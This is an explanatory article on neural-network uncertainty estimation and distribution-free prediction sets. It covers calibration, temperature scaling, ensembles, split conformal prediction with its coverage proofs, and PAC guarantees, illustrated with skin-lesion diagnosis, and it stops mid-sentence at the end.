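# Uncertainty estimates and distribution-free prediction sets for neural networks, including networks trained by federated learning

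## What a network's confidence score says and what a prediction set adds

A neural network that sorts images into classes gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, which people commonly read as the chance that the answer is right. Researchers in uncertainty estimation study how well these numbers match how often networks err, and how to produce better ones. A prediction set lists several possible answers instead of one, and a mathematical proof bounds how often the list leaves out the true answer. Statisticians call the bound distribution-free because it holds for any distribution of the data, provided that the examples used to build the sets and later examples come from the same distribution.

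In a hypothetical example, a network classifies photographs of skin lesions as mole, melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or keratosis (a harmless rough growth). For one patient it outputs 95% for mole, 4% for melanoma and 1% for keratosis, but the biopsy finds melanoma. Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) found similar failures in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, where nearly all of their models misclassified some lesion images with high confidence.

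The error has two possible explanations. The network may be overconfident, for example right only 80% of the time when it outputs 95%. Or the 95% may be accurate, and this patient is one of the one in twenty for whom the network is wrong. We can't tell which from a single mistake. More accurate probabilities would fix the first problem but not the second.

### Where the 95% comes from

The last layer of the network produces one raw number per diagnosis, the logit. Say the logits are 4.55 for mole, 1.39 for melanoma and 0 for keratosis. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

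p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit of diagnosis k. The three exponentials are about 95, 4 and 1, so the shares are 95%, 4% and 1%. This step does not check the output against how often the network has been right. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) pointed out in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that the function producing the logits extrapolates, so an image far from anything in the training data can receive a softmax output near 1.

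Training tends to push up the network's highest class probability. The usual training loss, the cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true class. Raising the probability of the true diagnosis from 95% to 99% on a training image cuts that image's loss from 0.051 to 0.010. Once a large network classifies almost every training image correctly, higher confidence is the main way left to lower the loss. This leads to overconfidence because the training set is finite and the network can fit it almost perfectly. With unlimited data it would not, since the true probabilities minimise the expected cross-entropy.

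That account goes back to Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities for the same images became less reliable, as measured by cross-entropy. Deeper and wider networks also gave less reliable probabilities in their experiments, as did networks with a weaker penalty on large weights, though the paper does not claim to have shown causes. Later theoretical results are more mixed. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, cite results on simpler models in which calibration first worsens and then improves, or the reverse, as the number of parameters grows.

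### Calibrated probabilities and temperature scaling

Calibrated probabilities match observed frequencies. If Ŷ is the network's top answer, P̂ its confidence in that answer and Y the truth, the requirement is

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p.

Among all lesions whose top answer gets 95% confidence, 95% of the top answers should therefore be right. Researchers usually measure miscalibration by grouping test cases into bins of similar confidence and taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. If the network is right on 160 of the 200 lesions in the 95% bin, its accuracy there is 80% and the gap is 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap across bins, weighted by the number of cases in each.

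A program can have a low calibration error and still have no clinical use. About 70% of the lesions in the collection that Koole and colleagues used are benign, so a program that ignored the image and always output "benign, 70%" would have nearly perfect calibration on that collection.

Temperature scaling is the standard repair. It divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

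p_k(T) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Mattei and Loureiro show that the same result follows from the probabilities alone: raise each to the power 1/T and rescale so that they sum to 1. For T = 2 this means square roots. The roots of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 are 0.975, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 1.275, so the output becomes:

| Diagnosis | Raw output (T = 1) | T = 2 | T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 95% | 76% | 69% |
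| Melanoma | 4% | 16% | 20% |
| Keratosis | 1% | 8% | 11% |

The last column is close to a real case. *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) reports a fitted temperature of 2.5025 for its classifier, which suggests that the raw confidences were well above the accuracy. No temperature changes the order of the diagnoses, so mole still comes first and the network's answer for the patient with melanoma remains wrong.

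To choose T, engineers minimise the cross-entropy on labelled examples that the network did not train on. Because T is the only parameter to fit, there is little risk of overfitting. Guo and colleagues cut the calibration error of their 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% this way. The method relies on future cases resembling the examples used for fitting. It also fails if the network makes no mistakes on those examples, because the best temperature is then zero and the scaled network puts 100% on its top answer every time. With a small sample, this can happen by luck. Mattei and Loureiro's simplest remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1.

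### How well current networks are calibrated

The 2017 finding that modern networks are overconfident no longer holds as a general rule. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. The three newest designs in their comparison were underconfident: they were right more often than their confidence implied. One of them, ConvNeXt, reached 86.2% accuracy with a calibration error of 9.4%, against 81.8% and 3.8% for the older Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling brought the errors down to 1.6% and 2.1%. (Underconfidence calls for a temperature below 1, so the safeguard that Mattei and Loureiro suggest for small samples would block the correction here.)

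Temperature scaling failed when the images changed greatly. On heavily corrupted photographs, a temperature fitted on clean ones left EVA, another of the new networks, worse calibrated than no scaling, by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points at the two strongest levels of corruption. The ImageNet pattern also did not hold for medical images. When Hekler and colleagues retrained such networks on four medical collections, including one of 10,015 images of pigmented skin lesions, classification error and calibration error again rose and fell together. They attribute the robustness seen on ImageNet to extensive pretraining on similar images, which is seldom possible in medicine.

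Koole and colleagues pooled 92,092 images of skin lesions from 18 sources. A plain softmax classifier had a calibration error of 3.5% when it separated malignant from non-malignant lesions, and 5.9% on five diagnostic classes. These errors are modest, but they were measured on test images from the same sources as the training images. They are also averages, so the classifier can still be confident and wrong on individual images.

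Language models can also write out a second kind of confidence score when a user asks for one, and this number need not agree with any softmax output. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared such ratings with dermatologists' opinions on 318 cases photographed by patients. At the top rating, five out of five, at least one of three dermatologists had listed the same diagnosis in 67% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 47% for the older GPT-4o-mini. Agreement was higher at higher ratings. Because dermatologists can be wrong, the study measures accuracy only indirectly.

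Broader tests mostly agree. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) ran a more extreme test in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and its success rate fell far below its stated probabilities. Part of that gap probably comes from the selection, since choosing problems with high estimates favours those whose estimates are too high. Even so, the problems it settled had more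 often than not received the higher probabilities. Confidence scores often give a useful ranking despite unreliable magnitudes, and prediction sets use the ranking.

### Uncertainty from the model itself

Temperature scaling adjusts the output of a single trained network. Other methods estimate how much the answer would change if the network were slightly different.

An ensemble is a direct way to estimate uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains several networks on the same data, five by default, and averages their probabilities. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the data in a different order. Suppose five such networks give "mole" 95%, 90%, 85%, 55% and 40%. The average is 73%, and the spread reveals a disagreement that a single network's score could not. Ensembles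 seem to work best on unfamiliar inputs, where the networks have no shared training data to make them agree. The method assumes that the networks disagree where they are wrong. If all five have learned the same misleading cue and give "mole" 95%, the average is also 95% and there is no spread to indicate the error.

Dropout sampling gets a similar spread from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on after training and passing the same image through the network many times, with different units off each time, then averaging the outputs and looking at how they vary. The main advantage is that this works with any network already trained with dropout. *MelanomaNet* (2025) makes ten passes per lesion and divides the total uncertainty into a part that more training data could reduce and a part that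 reflects ambiguity in the image. It flags a case for clinical review when the total exceeds 0.5. That cutoff is a value of entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities spread over the diagnoses, and should not be read as an error rate.

Gal and Ghahramani justified reading this spread as uncertainty by proving that training with dropout approximates inference in a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that places a probability distribution over functions. In this approximation, weights vary only by being randomly on or off, and the engineer's choice of dropout rate largely determines how much they vary. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) describes extreme sensitivity to that rate on ImageNet, where even 0.1, the best rate on a smaller benchmark, performed badly. According to the tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design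 and Health Prognostics* (2023), some researchers argue that the method is not Bayesian, because it does not converge to the exact answer on test problems where that answer is known.

A Bayesian neural network takes the idea to its conclusion. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over all possible settings w of the weights, and uses the training data to turn the prior into a posterior. The prediction averages over every setting in proportion to its posterior probability:

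p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw

If the prior is sound and the computation exact, this is a principled way to describe the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data, and its advantage should be greatest when data are scarce. But nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of useful size, and researchers mostly choose priors over millions of weights for convenience. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues noted that the quality of the estimates depends on the approximation and on whether the prior is "correct".

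Koole and colleagues compared all three approaches on the same skin lesions, using five members or five passes for each. The Bayesian approach was Flipout, which learns a distribution for each weight.

| Method (five diagnostic classes) | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 87.0% | 5.9% |
| Ensemble | 88.7% | 1.9% |
| Dropout sampling | 90.2% | 5.9% |
| Flipout | 76.3% | 5.7% |

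The ensemble had by far the best probabilities. Flipout's training was unstable, so its results reflect the difficulty of the approximation more than Bayesian reasoning itself. All of these results come from one network design.

The methods largely agreed on which lesions were hard. On the simpler malignant-or-not task, referring the most uncertain 20% of cases to a clinician would cut the ensemble's error rate from 7.4% on all cases to 2.5% on the rest. On a test set of about 5,900 images, the clinician would still not see roughly 120 of the 440 or so errors. Some of these are probably the misleading images. Entropy fell and overconfidence peaked on lesions that nearly every method got wrong, including that of the patient with the 95% mole, so a rule that refers uncertain cases would not catch them.

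### What a prediction set is

Unlike the methods above, a prediction set comes with a bound on how often it fails, and it requires little of the network.

The construction begins with a score s(x, y), a number for how badly a candidate answer y fits an input x. A simple choice is one minus the softmax output. For the patient above, mole scores 0.05, melanoma 0.96 and keratosis 0.99. The prediction set contains every answer whose score is at most a threshold q:

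C(x) = { y : s(x, y) ≤ q }

The threshold q comes from the calibration set, n labelled examples kept out of training and used only for this purpose. (Calibrating the network's probabilities is a different procedure, and any examples used to fit a temperature should also be kept separate.) With 1,000 lesions whose diagnoses are known, for example, we compute the score of each lesion's true diagnosis. To allow the sets to miss the true diagnosis in a share ε = 0.1 of cases, we set q to roughly the value that 90% of these scores do not exceed.

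If this network often gives the true label a very low probability, q might be 0.97. The patient's set is then {mole, melanoma}, so the doctor sees melanoma listed. The network is as overconfident as before, but its past mistakes have raised the threshold. With a network that is usually right, q might be 0.6. The set would then be {mole}, and the patient would be one of the misses that ε permits. Prediction sets still miss some cases, but they fix the rate of misses in advance, even when the network's probabilities are poor.

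Coverage, P(Y ∈ C(X)), is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer, and the target is at least 1 − ε. Park, Matni and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*, call the complement, P(Y ∉ C(X)), the error of the set. They also add a failure probability δ, the chance of drawing a calibration set whose threshold yields an error above ε. Set size is the number of answers in the set or, when the set is an interval, its length.

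Prediction sets can have high coverage without being useful. Listing all three diagnoses for every patient gives 100% coverage but doesn't help the doctor choose between them. A rule that ignores the image and lists all three diagnoses for nine patients in ten and none for the tenth is just as uninformative, yet its coverage is exactly 90%. Sets are informative only when they are small, which no coverage theorem guarantees. Their size depends on how well the network's scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

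*Distribution-Free Federated Learning with Conformal Predictions* (Lu and Kalpathy-Cramer, 2021) compares two kinds of prediction set on images of skin lesions in seven classes. The naive baseline added diagnoses in order of softmax output until the total reached 90%. It listed all seven for every image, so its sets always contained the correct diagnosis but gave no information. Sets with a threshold chosen on a calibration set averaged 4.5 diagnoses and contained the correct one 98.2% of the time. The baseline result is odd, because an overconfident network reaches 90% with its first one or two diagnoses, and the rule as described should then give sets that are too small. The paper nevertheless takes the result as confirming that softmax outputs are overconfident. The baseline is a better illustration of an uninformative prediction set than a test of the rule.

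The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new case are equally likely to have come in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. When it holds, the new patient's score is no more likely to rank high than any calibration score, and the coverage proof requires little else. In a clinic, the condition can fail for ordinary reasons. One hospital in the data of Koole and colleagues photographed lesions on a white background while the other sources used black, and every method had its lowest accuracy on that hospital's images. A threshold set on the other hospitals' images would have had no guarantee for that hospital.

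### When the data stay in several hospitals

Medical images are often too sensitive to pool. Federated learning trains one network on data that stay with their owners, called clients, who send only updates or summaries to a server. The simplest version is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017.

With K = 3 hospitals, the server sends each hospital the current network, in which one of the weights is 0.50. Each hospital trains the network for a while on its own photographs of lesions, and that weight moves to 0.56 at the first, 0.44 at the second and 0.62 at the third. The hospitals send back their weights but keep their photographs. The server averages the three values to get 0.54, does the same for every other weight, and sends out the new network for the next round. In many implementations, each hospital counts toward the average in proportion to its number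 of training images.

The calibration data are also spread across clients. Client k holds n_k of the N labelled examples, and the threshold has to be computed without moving them. Lu and Kalpathy-Cramer had each client compute its own threshold and then averaged the thresholds, which reduced the average skin-lesion set from 4.5 diagnoses to 3.6. They simulated their four hospitals by splitting one public dataset. Real hospitals differ in patients, cameras and referral habits. This heterogeneity undermines exchangeability, because a new patient at one hospital is not a random draw from the pooled data.

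### What kinds of evidence there are

Coverage can be proved for every network and every data distribution that meets the proof's conditions, but the proof cannot show that a given clinic meets them or that the sets will be small enough to use.

Benchmark experiments fill some of that gap. They measure coverage and set size on stored data with known answers, so they can expose a broken assumption, and they are the only practical way to learn how large the sets are. But their findings are limited to that data. Koole and colleagues' collection has at most six malignant test images for each of the three darkest skin types, too few to support any claim about cancer detection in those patients. No clinician reviewed the cases that their methods flagged.

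It takes a trial with doctors to find out whether they decide better when they see {mole, melanoma} than when they see "mole, 95%", preferably a trial that assigns the two displays at random. These trials usually use selected cases, without the time pressure or consequences of a real clinic. Field studies observe a system in use, with new cameras, changing patients and staff who may stop reading the sets after a month. They give the most direct evidence of whether a system is safe to deploy, but so much changes at once that they also make it hardest to tell which factor made the difference.

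## The proof that prediction sets are right on average

The coverage guarantee for prediction sets has a short proof and holds for a network of any quality. The guarantee applies to split conformal prediction, which sets the threshold using only the network's outputs. Conformal prediction methods decide whether to include an answer in the set by comparing its score with the scores of earlier labelled cases. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the split version as the most widely used form.

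### The procedure

"Split" refers to the labelled data, which the engineer divides at random into two parts.

1. Train the network on one part and then leave it unchanged. The other part is the calibration set of n examples.
2. Compute the score of the true answer for each calibration example: s_i = s(X_i, Y_i).
3. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
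4. For a new input x, list every answer that scores at most q. This list is the prediction set C(x).

With n = 99 calibration lesions and ε = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (1 − 0.1) × (99 + 1) = 90. Nine of the 99 true diagnoses have scores above it.

The formula uses n + 1 because the new case is ranked along with the n calibration examples. With n = 100, the 90th smallest score would give coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, just short of the 90% target, so the formula picks the 91st, which gives 91/101, or 90.1%. If the calibration set is very small, k can exceed n, in which case the procedure sets q to infinity and includes every possible answer in the prediction set. This happens with fewer than nine examples at ε = 0.1, and with fewer than 99 at ε = 0.01. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) includes this rule in its definition by adding an infinite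 score to the list before picking the threshold.

### The rank argument

The new patient's true diagnosis Y_{n+1}, which is still unknown, has a score S_{n+1}. The prediction set contains this diagnosis exactly when S_{n+1} ≤ q. Coverage is therefore the probability that S_{n+1} is at most q, the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores.

Assume that the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable and, for now, that no two scores are equal. The same fixed formula produces all n + 1 scores, so the scores are exchangeable as well. Sort them all together. The new score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 places. If it lands in place k or lower, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so it does not exceed the threshold. If it lands any higher, it does. Hence

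P(Y_{n+1} ∈ C(X_{n+1})) = k / (n + 1) = ⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉ / (n + 1).

Rounding up can only raise the numerator, and by less than 1, which gives a bound on each side:

1 − ε ≤ P(Y_{n+1} ∈ C(X_{n+1})) ≤ 1 − ε + 1/(n + 1).

For the 99 lesions, the new score can land in 100 places and the set contains the truth in 90 of them, so coverage is exactly 90%. The upper bound is 91%. Marques (2023) derives the exact coverage, k/(n + 1), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*. For the upper bound, Angelopoulos and Bates cite *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* by Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016).

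This argument doesn't depend on the network's accuracy or the shape of the data distribution. It does require that the network wasn't trained on the calibration examples. If it had been, it would probably give their true diagnoses unusually high probabilities. Their scores would then be too low, and a new patient's score would tend to rank above them.

Ties between scores loosen the upper bound on coverage but don't change the lower bound. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) shows that if up to d scores share the threshold's value, the upper bound rises to 1 − ε + d/(n + 1). In the extreme case, a network gives every diagnosis the same probability for every image, so all scores are equal, every set lists every diagnosis, and coverage is 100%. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores breaks the ties and restores the tighter bound.

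### Scores for a choice between classes

Take a second patient, with made-up probabilities for five diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Probability | One minus probability | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Melanoma | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Keratosis | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Dermatofibroma | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Suppose the score is one minus the probability of the class, and the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores is 0.88. The prediction set then contains every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.88, which means a probability of at least 12%. Here, those diagnoses are mole, melanoma and keratosis.

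This score is a good default. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, proved that if the probabilities are correct, applying a single cutoff to them gives the smallest sets on average of any rule with the same coverage. With a network's estimated probabilities, the coverage still holds, but the sets may not be the smallest.

Keeping sets small can leave some of them empty. If the network were more accurate and the threshold fell to 0.5, our patient's set would be empty, because even mole scores 0.55. Rare classes can also get low coverage. Sadinle and colleagues give an example with two overlapping classes, one of which makes up 95% of cases. At ε = 0.1, their set-up works out to coverage of about 94% for the common class and 9% for the rare one, which still averages 90% over all cases.

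Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, trace the unevenness to the use of one probability cutoff for easy and hard inputs alike, which causes trouble even when the probabilities are correct. Their alternative, which later papers call adaptive prediction sets (APS), ranks the classes from most to least likely and adds up probabilities until it reaches the class in question:

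s(x, y) = total probability of y and of every class ranked above it.

The last column of the table contains these scores. They need their own threshold, computed from the APS scores of the same 99 lesions. If that threshold were 0.98, the patient's set would also include basal cell carcinoma. APS is based on what one would do with perfect probabilities, which is to list classes from most to least probable until their total reaches 90%. Because a network's probabilities are imperfect, the calibration set determines the total needed, which may be 98% or 85%.

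The original version includes randomness because the running total of class probabilities rises in jumps and can overshoot the target. Romano and colleagues give an example with three classes whose true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A 90% set contains the first two classes. For a 50% set, the first class alone covers 60%, so the rule drops it one time in six, which brings coverage to exactly 50% but leaves some inputs with an empty set. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, practitioners usually skip the randomisation.

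With many classes, APS sets can become very large. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, found that the ranking of a network's many improbable classes is mostly noise. When the true class happens to lie deep in that tail, its cumulative score is close to 1, and enough such cases push the threshold up for everyone. Their remedy, regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), adds a penalty for low-ranked classes:

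s(x, y) = cumulative probability + λ · max(0, rank of y − r).

Here r is the number of top-ranked classes with no penalty, and λ is the penalty added for each rank after that. With r = 2 and λ = 0.1, the score for keratosis rises from 0.89 to 0.99 and the score for basal cell carcinoma from 0.97 to 1.17. The calibration scores include the same penalties, so the proof still applies.

The comparison of the two scores on ImageNet used 100 random trials, each with 20,000 photographs for calibration and another 20,000 for testing. Both scores gave 90% coverage for every network below.

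| Network (2020 experiment) | Accuracy | Average APS set | Average RAPS set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 19.7 classes | 2.0 classes |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 12.3 | 2.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 16.2 | 4.4 |
| Inception | 69.5% | 89.1 | 5.3 |

ResNet-18 and Inception are almost equally accurate, but their APS sets differ in size by more than a factor of five. The tail probabilities presumably cause this, since the penalty removes most of the difference.

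The penalty also affects which images the sets miss. With ResNet-152, another of the networks, APS sets of more than 100 classes contained the true class 97% of the time, compared with 88% for sets of at most one class. Coverage was therefore too high on hard images and slightly too low on easy ones. A light penalty (λ = 0.001) evened out the coverage. At λ = 0.1, sets of seven to ten classes contained the true class only 71% of the time, and small sets on easy images made up the shortfall. Tuning RAPS for the smallest average set could therefore make it least reliable on the hardest cases without changing overall coverage.

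### Scores for numbers

When the answer is a number, the prediction set is usually an interval. The simplest score is the distance between the true value y and the network's prediction f(x), |y − f(x)|, which gives the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q. Its length is 2q for every input, so it is too long for easy cases and too short for hard ones.

One fix is to divide the distance by an estimate of the likely size of the error for that input. Any measure of uncertainty can serve as the estimate, including the spread of an ensemble or of dropout samples, and the calibration step corrects its overall scale. One version learns the estimate from the network's errors on its training data. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, point out that a large network can fit those data almost perfectly, so its errors there are a poor guide to its errors on new cases.

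Their own method has the network predict two quantiles. For ε = 0.1 these are a value l(x) that the truth should fall below 5% of the time and a value u(x) that it should fall below 95% of the time. Training uses a lopsided loss. For the upper quantile, each unit by which the prediction is too low costs 0.95, and each unit by which it is too high costs 0.05. The prediction settles where about 95% of outcomes lie below it. The score is the distance by which the truth falls outside the two quantiles, or a negative number if it falls inside:

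s(x, y) = max( l(x) − y, y − u(x) ).

Suppose the network predicts quantiles of 0.4 and 1.2 millimetres for a lesion's thickness. A true thickness of 1.5 scores 0.3, and a true thickness of 0.7 scores −0.3. The final interval runs from l(x) − q to u(x) + q. If the quantiles were too close together on the calibration set, q is positive and the interval widens. With q = 0.1, for example, it becomes 0.3 to 1.3. If the quantiles were too far apart, q is negative and the interval shrinks.

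Romano and colleagues tested the methods in 2019 on eleven benchmark datasets. They divided the outcomes in each dataset by their mean absolute value to make interval lengths comparable across datasets.

| Method (neural networks, ε = 0.1) | Average length | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 2.16 | 89.9% |
| Distance scaled by predicted error | 1.81 | 90.0% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.40 | 90.1% |
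| Quantiles without calibration | 1.49 | 88.5% |

The last row understates the risk of skipping the calibration step. Romano and colleagues cite earlier work in which the coverage of quantile networks ranged from the intended 95% to well below 50%, depending on how engineers had tuned them. The method's main drawback is that it needs a network trained for quantiles, with ε chosen beforehand, whereas the plain distance works with any existing predictor. The guarantee also doesn't determine on which side of the interval the misses fall. It is possible to control each side separately, but in the same experiments this raised the average length from 1.40 to 1.58.

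### What a poor network costs

The proof doesn't assume that the network is accurate, so even a useless network gives valid sets. For example, if the scores are random noise, then with n = 99 and ε = 0.1 the true answer still has a 90% chance of scoring at or below the threshold, but so does every wrong answer. The average set therefore contains 2.7 of three possible diagnoses, or 900 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

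A network could even be worse than random and always give the true diagnosis the lowest probability. With the class-probability score, a prediction set can then contain the true diagnosis only if it also contains every other diagnosis. At least 90% of the sets must therefore include every diagnosis to reach 90% coverage.

Real networks fail less completely, but their sets also grow as accuracy falls. In the ImageNet experiment of 2020, RAPS sets grew from 2.0 classes for the most accurate network to more than five for the two least accurate. Angelopoulos and colleagues then ran the same networks on ImageNet-V2, a separate collection of photographs on which all of them did worse. The accuracy of ResNeXt-101 fell from 79.3% to 67.8%. Its RAPS sets grew from 2.0 to 6.2 classes and still contained the correct class for 89.9% of the photographs. For Inception, the average set reached 20.5 classes.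 Coverage held only because the researchers computed new thresholds from 5,000 of the new photographs. The networks had trained on a different collection, but the proof requires exchangeability only between the calibration examples and the new case.

### Where the method comes from

Conformal prediction grew out of the theory of random sequences. Vladimir Vovk studied under the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov in Moscow, where he worked on what it means for a finite sequence to look random. In a long row of 0s with a single 1, a very short program can pick out the 1, but a program that picks out a particular 0 has to specify its position. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, using program length in this way to measure how atypical an element is led to the score in conformal prediction. Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed the method between 1996 and 1999,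 and Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in 2003.

The original version, now called full conformal prediction, has no separate calibration set. For each possible answer, it adds the new input to the data with that answer attached, retrains the model, and checks whether the new case's score is unusually high compared with the rest. Every example is used for training, but with a thousand classes, a single photograph requires at least a thousand training runs, which is impractical for a large network.

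Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced the split version in 2002. It needs only one training run, but the calibration examples can't be used for training. One compromise for small datasets, CV+, trains several networks, each on all but one portion of the data, and scores each example with the network that wasn't trained on it. With CV+, Romano and colleagues could prove coverage of only slightly less than 1 − 2ε for their classification method, but in their experiments coverage usually reached 1 − ε.

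### What the 90% is an average over

The probability in the theorem is taken over two random draws, the calibration set and the new case. If a thousand clinics used the same network, and each computed its own threshold from its own 99 biopsied lesions and then saw one new patient, all from the same population, about 900 of the thousand prediction sets would contain the true diagnosis. This is called marginal coverage. It also averages over patients, so the sets that miss the diagnosis may be mostly for patients in one group, which is why *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* treats marginal coverage as insufficient for subgroups.

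A real clinic is only one of the thousand. Drawing a new calibration set for each patient would require 99 newly biopsied lesions every time, so the clinic computes one threshold, say 0.88, and keeps it. The calibration scores are then fixed, and the clinic's coverage is the share of its patients whose true diagnosis scores at most 0.88. That share can be above or below 90%. If the 99 lesions happened to be easy ones, the threshold is too low, and seeing more patients will not correct it because the same threshold applies to all of them.

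## Proofs for the calibration set actually drawn

A clinic's coverage varies around 90% according to a known probability distribution that does not depend on its network or its patients. The same distribution can be used to choose a threshold that gives at least 90% coverage at nearly every clinic, though this makes the prediction sets larger.

### How coverage varies between calibration sets

Suppose that no two scores are equal and that the calibration lesions are independent draws from the clinic's patients. Replace each lesion's score with the share of all patients whose true diagnosis scores no higher. A lesion that scores above 70% of patients becomes 0.70. The replaced score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, the clinic's coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta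 distribution:

coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

For the 99 lesions and the 90th smallest score, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Of the thousand clinics, about 460 would have coverage below 90%, and about 60 below 85%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that ties between scores cannot make coverage more likely to fall below any given level.

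A larger calibration set narrows the spread. With 999 lesions the standard deviation is just under 1 percentage point. But nearly half of the clinics would still fall below 90%, because the distribution stays centred there.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2018), first presented in 2012, includes an early experiment that shows this kind of variation. The experiment built prediction sets for a spam filter based on decision trees, with 999 calibration messages and a target error of 5%. Over eight random splits of the data, the measured error ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%. Part of that range comes from the test sets, which had only 1,000 messages each, and part from retraining the filter for each split.

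### A guarantee with two probabilities

A PAC prediction set has a guarantee for the calibration set that the clinic actually has. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory that goes back to Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. The requirement is

P_cal [ P( Y ∉ C(X) | calibration set ) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is the clinic's error, taken over new patients only because the threshold is already fixed. The outer probability, P_cal, is over the draw of the calibration set. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, we expect at least 950 of the thousand clinics to have a threshold that misses at most 10% of their patients. The error is still an average over each clinic's patients.

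This kind of guarantee goes back to 1941, when the statistician Samuel Wilks worked out how many measurements one needs before the range between two of them contains a given share of a population with a given probability. Statisticians call such a range a tolerance region. Wilks needed no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For example, the largest of 59 measurements is above at least 95% of the population with 95% probability, because the chance that all 59 fall in the lower 95% is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2023) traces PAC guarantees back to Wilks's work and to Abraham Wald's in 1943.

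Vovk connected tolerance regions to conformal prediction. Once the network is fixed, each calibration example has one score, that of its true answer, and an upper tolerance limit for these scores is a threshold for prediction sets. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) develops the same connection. Vovk proved two bounds on the chance that a calibration set gives prediction sets with too high an error rate, one exact and one simpler but looser. Park and colleagues later derived a bound for neural networks, which they say can be shown to be equivalent to one of Vovk's, and added an explicit algorithm for finding the threshold.

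### Deriving the rule

Let q* be the threshold that misses exactly a fraction ε of all patients. Nobody knows its value, but each calibration lesion scores above it with probability ε. The lesions are independent, so the number of the n calibration lesions that score above q* follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε.

Now set the threshold q so that exactly m calibration lesions score above it. These are the calibration misses. The error exceeds ε only if q is below q*. In that case every lesion above q* is also above q, so at most m lesions are above q*. The reverse holds too: if at most m lesions are above q*, then q is no higher than q*. The chance of drawing a bad calibration set is therefore the chance of m or fewer heads:

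P_cal(error > ε) = Σ_{i=0}^{m} (n choose i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(n−i)

The rule is to allow the largest m for which this sum is at most δ. A larger m means a lower threshold and smaller sets, so this is the least cautious choice that still meets the guarantee. In practice the engineer does the following:

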